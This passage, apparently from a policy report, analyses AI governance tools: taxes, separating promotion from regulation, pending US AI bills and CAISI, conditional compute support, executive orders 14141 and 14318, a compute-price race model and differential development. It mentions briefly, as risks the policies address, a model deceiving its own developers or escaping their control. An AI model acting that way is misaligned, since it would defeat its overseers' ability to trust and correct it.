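Han and colleagues then let careful teams slow down reckless rivals or speed up other careful teams, though doing either also slows the team that does it. In the middle range, these sanctions generally reduce recklessness more than the rewards do, except when a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the other team by much more. Below 33%, effective sanctions still discourage recklessness even though the teams as a group would gain from it, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards do not have that side effect. The paper recommends rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when it is clearly very dangerous.

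That advice depends on the model's assumption that a disaster ruins only the team that caused it, which many readers would reject. The assumption leaves out one of the two market failures, harm to outsiders. If a reckless team's disaster also hurt other people, precautions would be worthwhile at risks well below 33%, and much of what the model counts as over-regulation would be ordinary protection of the public. In the model, other teams also hand out the sanctions and rewards, rather than a government. The finding that both tools change how fast developers move, as well as how carefully they work, still holds.

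Taxes are the standard remedy for harm to others. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons for taxing AI: to make companies pay for the harm they cause, to spread AI's gains and burdens more fairly, and to fund regulators. They point out that a tax is also easier to pass in the United States, because budget reconciliation lets the Senate approve it with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 of 100 votes. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

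One tax cannot do all three jobs equally well, because it has a single rate. To correct harm, the rate should equal the damage done by one more unit of the taxed activity. To pay for inspectors, the tax should bring in a steady sum every year. The more a tax discourages an activity, the less of that activity remains and the less money the tax raises.

Governments would also have to decide what to tax. Electricity use can be metered, but Faivre and Cen concede that officials can hardly quantify unlikely disasters in advance, so they would have to tax a proxy for that danger, such as computing power. Where a harm is hard to reverse, Faivre and Cen favour taxing it early in the supply chain, because a tax on customers' use of a finished model comes too late. But they also warn that a tax on every kind of training would discourage companies from further training the models they buy in. In Tsoy's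 model, firms do their own safety work during that further training, so a badly designed safety tax could make products less safe. Faivre and Cen list slower innovation and companies moving to low-tax countries among the other drawbacks, so a tax introduced for safety would also reduce speed and competitiveness.

These side effects are a reason not to leave each instrument to an office that considers only that instrument's goal. They do not refute the case for two instruments, and Fischer and Newell's emissions price also had side effects.

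### Should the promoter also be the regulator?

Many supporters of separate instruments also want a separate agency to run each one. The best theoretical argument for this comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who in 1991 analysed the case of an employee with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The more the employer rewards the measured task, the more the employee neglects the other. One of their remedies was to give the two tasks to different people. Politicians can count the results of promoting an industry, such as power stations and revenue, but they can't easily count the accidents that good regulation prevents. An agency with both jobs will therefore tend to favour promotion, even if everyone in it is honest.

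American history seems to support this. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and also to protect the public from them. In the early 1970s, some of the commission's reactor specialists testified at public hearings that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling. Critics said the agency was too lenient with an industry it had fostered. Congress abolished it in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a different agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

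Even after the split, the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, many of whose staff had come from the previous agency, a presidential commission found after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. Since then the more common complaint has been that the NRC is too cautious. An agency responsible only for safety gets the blame for accidents but little credit for power stations that open on time, so the bias that Holmström and Milgrom described can also favor caution. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress partly reversed its separation of the two goals fifty years earlier by telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

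Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but changed its mission. A 1958 law had made the agency responsible for both keeping flying safe and promoting air travel. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades, killing 110 people, and investigators partly blamed weak supervision by the FAA. That October Congress removed promoting aviation from the agency's central mission and made safety its highest priority. In their report, the legislators said they did not mean to change how the FAA worked, only to address a public perception that its two duties conflicted.

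Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House committee that investigated the crashes criticised the FAA for leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Congress had removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation more than 20 years earlier, so it is hard to blame that duty. The FAA more likely relied on Boeing because the company employed most of the people who understood the aircraft.

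The most often cited case is the Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department agency that leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. Most commentators assumed that the pursuit of revenue had corrupted the inspections.

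Christopher Carrigan examined that story in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He compared the scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes in the 2000s. Agencies that combined regulation with other work did worse on average than agencies that only regulated or did not regulate at all, which supports separating regulation from other work. His history of the Minerals Management Service does not support that lesson, because the people who collected the money and the people who oversaw drilling already worked in largely separate parts of the organisation. The agency favoured expansion mainly because presidents, members of Congress and much of the public wanted more American oil, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same political pressure.

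Carrigan also argues that combining the two jobs can make sense when they depend on each other, for instance when both need the same information about the same companies. His averages may overstate the benefit of splitting agencies, since legislators may give extra tasks to agencies whose work is already difficult. The record supports separation as a modest improvement, but not the belief that an agency's structure explains most regulatory failures. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that expertise matters at least as much as structure.

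### AI agencies in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, combines the two roles. It enforces the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models and helps run programmes that support European AI companies. Separate units handle regulation, safety, innovation and robotics. Salazar's reform would suggest dividing the office. But the biggest concession to industry so far, the delay to the "high-risk" rules, came from the Commission as a whole. The delay also needed new legislation, so an independent regulator could have objected to it but not prevented it.

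The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it new duties, including opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI can advise and test but cannot give companies orders.

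Several bills would turn CAISI, or something like it, into a regulator. One discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would give CAISI many jobs at once. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put it forward in June. CAISI would have to ensure continued American leadership in AI research, speed up adoption, and measure and reduce national security risks. It would also license the private auditors who check the largest developers, read their reports and refer suspected violations to the Attorney General. In its annual report, it would compare American and foreign capabilities and could recommend deregulation.

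The draft would partly separate these roles by barring any government from using information that a company gives CAISI under CAISI's general duties to regulate that company's activity. This would encourage companies to be frank with CAISI's researchers, but it could also prevent the agency's regulators from acting on something their colleagues know. Carrigan's argument for combining jobs that need the same information would be weaker for such an agency.

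The draft also builds the trade-off between goals into its safety standard. Auditors would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. So even auditors with no duty to promote AI would have to estimate a model's benefits, and those who expected greater benefits would pass more models.

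Safety groups objected to the draft for another reason. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and one group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with heavier duties for larger developers. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

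In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators leaked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would in effect have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop an AI model, and only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. That would have replaced scattered powers with a single regulator that could rarely act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market.

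By early December three stronger bills were under discussion. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had outlined their SAFE AI Act and then released a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three, and the table adds the June draft.

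| | Who tests or audits | How the government could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and court orders to comply with transparency rules | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws stay |
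| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence: no release without approval | Stronger state laws stay |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release | Stronger state laws stay |

All three December bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow. In June, a Commerce directive took Anthropic's two models off the market. That does not fit the simple lesson from the Minerals Management Service, which is that putting the regulator there is a mistake and it will be soft on AI companies. Carrigan's explanation, that an office inside a department does what the administration of the day wants, fits better. This administration wanted rapid deployment on some days and an emergency stop on others. A separate AI office within Commerce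 would answer to the same Secretary and President.

Some of the sponsors are more worried about the companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This combination of a standard and liability is broadly in line with Shavell's argument. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

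The regulator's knowledge and money may matter more than its place in the government. Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for 2026, according to Faivre and Cen. In August, the Institute for Progress recommended at least $84 million a year, and the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from auditors and large developers. Fees would make the budget steadier. Faivre and Cen cite tobacco, where companies' fees help pay for federal regulation. The Institute for Progress also wants clearer and more specialised roles for each agency, but it warns against creating a regulatory system that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

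A regulator without enough experts of its own has to borrow them from the industry, as the FAA did from Boeing. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on outside auditors, but auditors also need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for a handful of labs. The June draft would at least have CAISI write conflict-of-interest rules for the auditors. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside the companies, where they could see models before the companies use them internally. But the testers would work every day alongside the people they are meant to check, and some would probably want jobs there.

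## Tying compute support to safety conditions

Companies might be more willing to let government testers in if they got something in return. A frontier data centre needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and governments control some of these and can speed up others. *Conditional support* means giving public money, compute, land or permits only to developers that meet stated requirements. Its supporters think this one instrument can serve both speed and safety. It may not need a new law, because companies take on the requirements by signing a contract.

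### One offer with two settings

In the earlier worked example, a government met its targets of 3 more points of speed and 1 more point of safety by using 2 units of compute subsidy and 1 unit of safety requirement. Suppose it now offers the two as a package, so that a company gets the subsidy only if it accepts the requirement. The package adds the same 3 points of speed and 1 point of safety, so to an official who sees only the package, one instrument appears to have hit two targets.

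That works only because the package has the right ratio of subsidy to requirement. If the government later wants 2 points of safety and still 3 of speed, it can't just hand out a second package, because two packages give 6 points of speed. It has to change the package to 2.2 units of subsidy and 1.4 of the requirement. A conditional subsidy therefore has two settings, the amount of help and the strictness of the conditions, and they count as two instruments under Tinbergen's rank condition. If Congress writes the conditions into a statute and lets officials vary only the budget, the government has only one instrument.

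Companies can refuse a package that ties compute support to safety conditions, which is the main difference between it and a separate policy for each. They will accept only if the support is worth more to them than the burden of the conditions, which limits how much a government can ask. But because the government compensates each company for its own burden, a company doesn't have to trust its competitors to take the same precautions.

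### What a government could ask for

*Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023), by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik, classifies deals that attach conditions to public support. Its first criterion is the behaviour the government wants from companies, such as making a product widely available, taking their work in a particular direction, sharing profits or reinvesting them. The other criteria are whether conditions are fixed or negotiated with each company, how the two sides share risks and rewards, and whether compliance can be measured. Safety conditions mostly try to steer a company's work, and their main weakness is that compliance is hard to measure.

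The most detailed proposal for AI came from the Institute for Progress in early 2025, in the last part of its series *Compute in America*. It proposed that the federal government create *Special Compute Zones*, where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest then running. The government would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plant. It would also use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president put urgent orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers delivered sooner. In return, companies would have to spend enough on security to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as Chinese state hackers, from stealing their models.

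The argument rests on a market failure that leads companies to spend too little on security. If China stole a leading American model, the whole United States would suffer, but a company that pays for strong security bears the full cost itself and may fall behind competitors that don't. Power is a good incentive to offer in exchange for better security because it is scarce and, compared with chips, cheap. By IFP's figures, the equipment for one top AI chip cost about $11,250 a year when spread over four years, and the electricity to run it about $550. Companies therefore care much more about when they get power than about its price.

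IFP listed existing standards that companies in the zones should meet, including the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and the strictest federal baseline for cloud services. It admitted that these would not stop the best attackers. It wanted intelligence agencies to help by screening staff, tracking hardware shipments and running test attacks on the data centres to find weak points.

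These conditions address theft and misuse, so a company could meet all of them and still train a model that deceives its own developers. The zones would promote speed and competitiveness (since a stolen model helps a rival), but only one part of the third goal, safety.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, would use conditions for different purposes. In *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, it says it would prefer no data centres on public land. If Congress allows them, it wants them publicly owned and used for public research. For companies that receive any federal support, it proposes a ban on tax breaks and on power from oil, gas or nuclear plants, a $5 million limit on executives' pay until comprehensive regulation is in place, and monthly reports on water and energy use. It would also forbid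 the fast federal approvals that IFP wants to trade for security, because they bypass local governments.

AI Now's list does little about the dangers of the models themselves, but its ideas on enforcement would also suit a safety condition. Companies that repeatedly broke the terms would lose their support and have to repay it with interest. Officials would check compliance against independent records, such as audited bills, rather than take a company's word for it.

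### Shares in exchange for help

A government can also attach conditions to its support by becoming a part-owner. In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that officials were discussing federal stakes in the big AI companies (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which might pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give up 5% (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). No legal mechanism for such stakes existed when the talks became public (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

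The US government has already exchanged support for shares outside frontier AI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, in return for shares. In August 2025 it had converted chip grants to Intel into a stake of roughly 10%. In that deal it gave up conditions attached to the grants, including its rights to reclaim money already paid and to share in Intel's profits, and it took no seat on the board.

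A stake in an AI company could also weaken safety policy by giving the government a reason to avoid rules that hurt the company's value. Abdullahi (2026) raised such regulatory conflicts in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. At Stan's $850 billion valuation of OpenAI, a 5% stake is worth $42.5 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund about $4 billion, or over $42 billion with Sanders's 50% stake. The Minerals Management Service faced the same kind of conflict, though Carrigan doubted that the conflict explained much.

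A government with an equal share in every leading lab would have no financial reason to favor one over another, and it would lose money if a reckless race ended in a disaster that hurt them all. But it could act on that interest only with voting power, which the US government largely gave up in the Intel deal.

### Executive Order 14141

The United States briefly adopted conditional support for frontier AI. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to identify, if possible, at least three sites on their own land and lease them to companies for frontier data centres. The selected companies would aim to start building by 1 January 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of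 2027.

The order offered companies no money. They had to pay for construction, new power lines, environmental reviews and the market value of the land. In return they got a site and help connecting to the grid, and the government set a goal of issuing all construction permits by the end of 2025.

The two departments were to write these security and evaluation conditions into the leases, as far as the law and national security allowed:

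- Companies had to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The standards covered everything at the site, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The Commerce Department's standards agency, which then included the AI Safety Institute, would choose them.
- Owners and operators had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations. It covered any model that they developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, and its purpose was to assess "national-security or other significant risks".
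- They had to report who was investing in the site and in the models, and to limit the role of any investor whom the departments considered a security threat.
- They had to cooperate in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and to offer the government access to those models on terms no worse than the market's.
- Within a year, the Defense Department had to issue stricter rules for protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. The Energy Department would then impose much the same rules, as far as the law allowed.

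Of the order's conditions, the evaluation condition came closest to a safety requirement in the full sense, but it was fairly weak. A company had to let the institute test its models, but the order did not require the models to pass or the company to delay a release if the results were bad. Still, a company that signed a lease would have had a contractual duty to cooperate with testers, whereas the 2026 framework is voluntary, at least on paper.

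The order also contained many conditions that had nothing to do with security. Companies had to buy enough new clean power to match a data centre's use hour by hour. They had to use, or plan to use, some American-made advanced chips, and they had to plan how to offer spare computing power to startups. Officials would choose the winners using 16 criteria, including wages, water use and the effect on competition.

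IFP thought the order was a good start, but that it did too little to speed up permits and relieve equipment shortages, shut out ordinary gas power, and set security requirements too weak to stop determined spies. IFP asked the Trump administration for a new order that fixed these problems.

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, apparently before any company had leased a site under it. The new order promises more help, with possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for large data centres and the factories and power plants that supply them. It also offers federal land and exemptions from environmental review. It attaches almost no conditions to this support. It tells agencies to act consistently with national security and mentions security on military bases,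 but it doesn't require companies to test models or protect their weights.

*President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025) criticizes Biden's order for burdening developers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". It does not object to the order's security or evaluation conditions, but revoking the order removed those too. A government that ties a widely shared goal to contested ones in one document puts the shared goal at risk when power changes hands. The risk is especially high with an executive order, because the next president can revoke it with one sentence.

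### A race for cheaper compute

Biden's order did not last long enough to show whether conditional support makes AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a theoretical model of how safety changes when a government changes the price of compute without attaching conditions.

In their model, several developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance, written *p*, and safety, written *s*. With *Xp* units of compute for performance and *Xs* units for safety, a developer gets

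p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work. The exponent β measures how quickly performance grows with compute, and α does the same for safety. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and if it is large, offsetting each gain in performance takes a lot of extra safety work.

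*s* is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 mean a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. A developer's chance of winning the race is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer loses *d*. In the main version any developer can cause the disaster, and in the other version only the winner can.

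The paper's first claim is that, when developers are identical, raising the price of compute for everyone makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the abstract and the claim itself agree.) The reason is easiest to see when each developer doubles both kinds of compute, which multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, for example, four times the compute doubles performance.

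- If θ is 1.5, the odds are multiplied by 0.84. A developer that started at odds of 4 goes from an 80% chance of avoiding disaster to 77%.
- If θ is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 1.19, and the same developer's chance rises to 83%.

A developer that doubles its performance compute needs 2.8 times as much safety compute to stay as safe as before in the first case, and 1.4 times as much in the second. Whether a general compute subsidy makes AI safer or more dangerous therefore depends on θ, and nobody has a good estimate of θ for the most serious risks. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 result that training chatbots to be harmless scaled with model size about as well as training them to be helpful, but that is a weak guide to loss of control.

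Their second claim is that, if θ is not too low, a small subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster more likely. The reason is much the same as in the first claim. The developer buys more compute and spends so much of it on performance that its safety work doesn't keep up. A very large subsidy makes a disaster less likely, and the probability of avoiding one approaches 100% as that developer's compute price approaches zero. Its competitors can then hardly compete, so it no longer gains much by adding performance. With two equal developers, a 10% increase in one's performance raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. If it already performs nine times as well as the other, the same increase raises its chance only from 90% to 90.8%. It then does better by spending its subsidised compute on safety, which makes it less likely that a disaster destroys the prize.

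This is not a recommendation to give one company almost free chips. As Jensen and colleagues point out, the result holds only if the prize is fixed. A better AI model is surely worth more even to a company with no competitors, so the winner would have a reason to keep pushing performance. The theoretical model also assumes that competitors can't quit, though one probably would. And the government would be creating a monopoly on a very powerful technology.

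Supporting the most careful company doesn't reliably work either, although limiting support to companies with a good safety record is an obvious condition to set. The paper tests two meanings of "careful". If a careful developer is one that thinks safety is hard to achieve, subsidising it is better than subsidising its competitor only when the two strongly disagree about that difficulty and only the winner can cause a disaster. If a careful developer is one that expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise its competitor, because the careful developer would not have cut many corners anyway, whereas the reckless one cuts more when it falls behind.

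Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically rather than proving them, because the equations are too complicated to solve by hand. They used a computer to search for the point at which no developer wants to change its plan, and accepted a claim if it held at every one of the many combinations of values they checked. They call the results robust observations about the model, which seems right, but the claims could fail at untested combinations.

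### Adding a condition to the model

The model has no conditional subsidy, so developers may use cheap compute however they like. The paper leaves to future work a contract that gives a discount in return for a promised level of safety. Han and colleagues' rewards for careful teams and Tsoy's subsidies for safety training come close, but they pay for careful work directly instead of exchanging general help for a promise. Jensen and colleagues also mention work by Stafford and Trager on a leader that shares technology with a competitor if the competitor leaves the race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with peaceful nuclear power if they give up weapons, inspired that idea.

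The paper's two equations can show roughly what a condition could do. In this example of the unfavourable case, with θ at 1.5, a developer uses 80 units of compute for performance and 20 for safety, and the government gives it another 100. The table compares three outcomes, ignoring competitors' reactions.

| | Compute for performance | Compute for safety | Performance | Odds of avoiding disaster |
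|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | 80 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Grant with no condition, same split | 160 | 40 | × 1.41 | × 0.84 |
| Half the grant must go to safety, and the company keeps its own safety work | 130 | 70 | × 1.27 | × 1.30 |
| Half the grant must go to safety, and the company moves its own safety compute to performance | 150 | 50 | × 1.37 | × 0.99 |

In the third row, conditional support improves both performance and safety, as its supporters hope. The developer gives up about a third of its performance gain, but its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 30% instead of falling by 16%.

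In the last row, the condition and the grant are the same, and the company complies fully. But it relies on public compute for its safety work and uses all of its own for performance, so the safety benefit disappears. Tsoy found the same problem with standards and subsidies for a model's supplier. To prevent it, a government would have to set a minimum safety share for the company's total compute, which means inspecting work that the government did not pay for. It could also set such a minimum by law for every developer, without a grant. Someone would also have to decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have a strong incentive to define it broadly.

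### What the help is worth

The grant in that example doubled the company's compute, and no government is offering anything like that. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, or roughly 2% of the country's GDP. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is less than 1% of that spending. If the grant in the example were 1 unit instead of 100, the condition in the third row would raise the odds of avoiding disaster by less than 1%.

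Carnegie's researchers built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center and concluded that subsidies would have to be very large to matter, because most of the cost is chips and servers, whose price is similar everywhere. They advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry.

Their model also suggests what a government could offer instead. The table shows how much of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value a typical American data center of that size would lose from various changes.

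| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |

A permit that arrives a year sooner is therefore worth over half a billion dollars to the company and costs the government very little. If the value grew in proportion to size, a year would be worth about $27 billion for one of IFP's 5-gigawatt zones. The government could probably get good security and a serious testing agreement in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that governments able to shorten approvals will have a lot of freedom in what they negotiate, although their examples are clean energy, grid investment and tax commitments. They also warn that their figures rest on public data and many contestable assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable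 than the amounts.

But Washington may not be able to speed things up by a whole year. The biggest delays come from shortages of transformers and turbines and from connecting to the grid, which involves utilities, regional operators, state regulators and landowners. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first.

Many companies also have a good alternative to federal land. OpenAI had the first part of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, partly on gas turbines at the site. A company with a site like that gains little from federal land, so it has little reason to accept conditions. The companies that accept might be those without good sites, and their models may not be the ones that most need testing.

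The federal government can also weaken its safety conditions by offering other help without them. A company has reason to accept conditions only for support beyond what it can get unconditionally, and Executive Order 14318 offers land, money and faster reviews with almost no conditions. State tax incentives, worth $338 million in Carnegie's example, further reduce the company's need for federal help. For the conditions to influence companies much, the federal government would have to withdraw some of the help it now gives freely.

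### Too many conditions

Every condition reduces the value of the support. By Carnegie's figures, conditions that took six months to satisfy would cancel about two-thirds of the benefit of getting a permit a year early. Biden's clean-power condition might have cancelled all of it, because on-site gas turbines can bring a data centre into operation a year or more sooner, and the order's definition of clean power excluded gas plants that don't capture nearly all their carbon. A company that gave up gas to get a federal site could easily have opened its data centre no sooner than it would have without the site, with no benefit left to offset the security and testing conditions. Under AI Now's much longer list of conditions, few companies would want federal support, and AI Now would probably not object to that.

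The best-known dispute of this kind is about the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion in grants to companies that build chip factories in the United States. Congress required recipients to pay construction workers locally prevailing wages and barred them from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. In February 2023 the Commerce Department added further conditions. Companies that sought more than $150 million had to submit a plan for their workers' child care and agree to share some unexpectedly high profits with the government. The department also favoured applicants that promised not to buy back their own shares.

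The columnist Ezra Klein called this "everything-bagel liberalism", after a bagel with so many toppings that they spoil it. He argued that the government was adding other worthy goals to a programme that already had a hard and urgent one, making advanced chips in America. The chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in 2023 that some of the conditions were unacceptable. The Commerce Department replied that child care was part of the main goal, because factories could not find enough workers without it.

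AI Now criticises the same programme for asking too little of companies. It says that many of the conditions were not legally binding and that the government weakened them in practice. Companies' promises to limit buybacks were voluntary. AI Now cites the ban on joint research and licensing with "foreign entities of concern" as a condition done well, because a company that breaks it may have to return its whole grant.

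The evidence on delay is mixed. The Commerce Department did not complete its $6.6 billion award to TSMC until November 2024, more than two years after the law passed. But TSMC started building before it had the money, and still accepted the terms. When it postponed its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, it blamed a shortage of skilled workers, which if anything supports the department's argument. Intel put off its Ohio factories for financial reasons, and Samsung's Texas plant was late mainly because it lacked customers. This does not prove that the conditions were harmless, because nobody can observe how fast the companies would have built without them, and companies do not announce what long negotiations cost them.

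Environmental review has the clearest record of causing delay, and it applied automatically because the money was federal. Micron's New York project had to wait for its review. In October 2024 Congress exempted many chip projects from such reviews, and Executive Order 14318 tries to do the same for data centres by presuming that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. Governments may make more room for a safety condition by removing old requirements like this one than by adding money.

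The CHIPS record also suggests a rough test for which conditions to include, which is whether they address risks that the support itself creates. The ban on expansion in China kept the subsidy from strengthening the rival it was meant to guard against, and neither party seriously opposed the ban. The profit-sharing and buyback terms served other purposes and had fewer defenders once the administration changed. By that test, a data centre lease should require companies to protect model weights and let the government evaluate models, because extra compute increases the dangers these conditions address. Requiring hourly clean power has a similar justification, since data centres strain the grid, but it takes much more time, and a government could pursue it through energy policy instead.

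## Differential development: funding protective technology ahead of dangerous technology

Besides attaching conditions to data-centre leases to change what companies do with public compute, a government can pay for protective research itself and try to get it finished before the danger arrives. This is *differential development*, which changes the order in which technologies arrive instead of speeding up or slowing down all of them. The clean-research subsidy that Acemoglu and colleagues recommended for the climate works in much the same way, because it moves scientists from dirty technology to clean.

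### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the principle in a 2002 paper on risks that could destroy humanity, and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He suspected that people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, unless science stops altogether. If so, there is little point in trying to prevent a dangerous invention permanently, but it still matters when it arrives. In the case of molecular nanotechnology, one of his early examples, he wanted defences in use before many countries could build the weapons.

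People who disagree about much else can accept funding protective technology first. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill everybody can both want faster development of vaccines against engineered viruses. Being wrong also does little harm, since vaccines and well-patched software are useful even if the feared attack never comes.

Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the principle for research funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, where governments brought low-emission technology forward. They would delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and advance those that reduce it, which they divide into three groups:

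- *Safety technologies* make the dangerous technology itself less harmful. A filter that stops an AI model from writing attack code is one.
- *Defensive technologies* protect people against it from outside, as a tool that patches software before attackers find the flaw does.
- *Substitutes* provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar power replaces coal, and a narrow model that only designs proteins might replace a general one for some medical research.

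Differential development works only if officials can tell early enough which technologies are dangerous and can change when they arrive. Climate policy meets both conditions fairly well. In AI, one model can be both protective and dangerous, because the skill that helps a bank's security team find a flaw also helps a thief find it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April worked around this problem by changing who had the skill first.

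Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea its best-known slogan, d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The name stands for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration, and the fields he wanted to speed up included air filtration, early detection of viruses and provably secure software. He feared that controlling dangerous technology centrally would give the controllers too much power, whereas good defences would let people protect themselves. In January 2025 he conceded that the defences might not be ready in time, and proposed legal liability and an emergency power to cut the world's available compute by 90% or more for a year or two as fallbacks.

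### A column with a zero in it

In Tinbergen's terms, differential development would add an instrument that changes the direction of research without changing its speed. In the worked example, each unit of the compute subsidy raises speed by 2 points and lowers safety by 1. If a unit of grants for safety research raises safety by 2 and has no effect on speed, the government needs 1.5 units of subsidy and 1.25 of grants to gain 3 points of speed and 1 of safety. With the safety requirement, it needed 2 units of subsidy because it had to make up for the speed lost to the requirement. The agencies in Mundell's problem would also no longer have to keep adjusting to each other, because the grants don't affect speed and the office in charge of speed could set the subsidy once.

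This argument assumes that grants for safety research have no effect on the speed of AI development. They will affect it if the compute for that research is taken from capability research, or if the findings help companies build stronger models.

### Who gives up the compute

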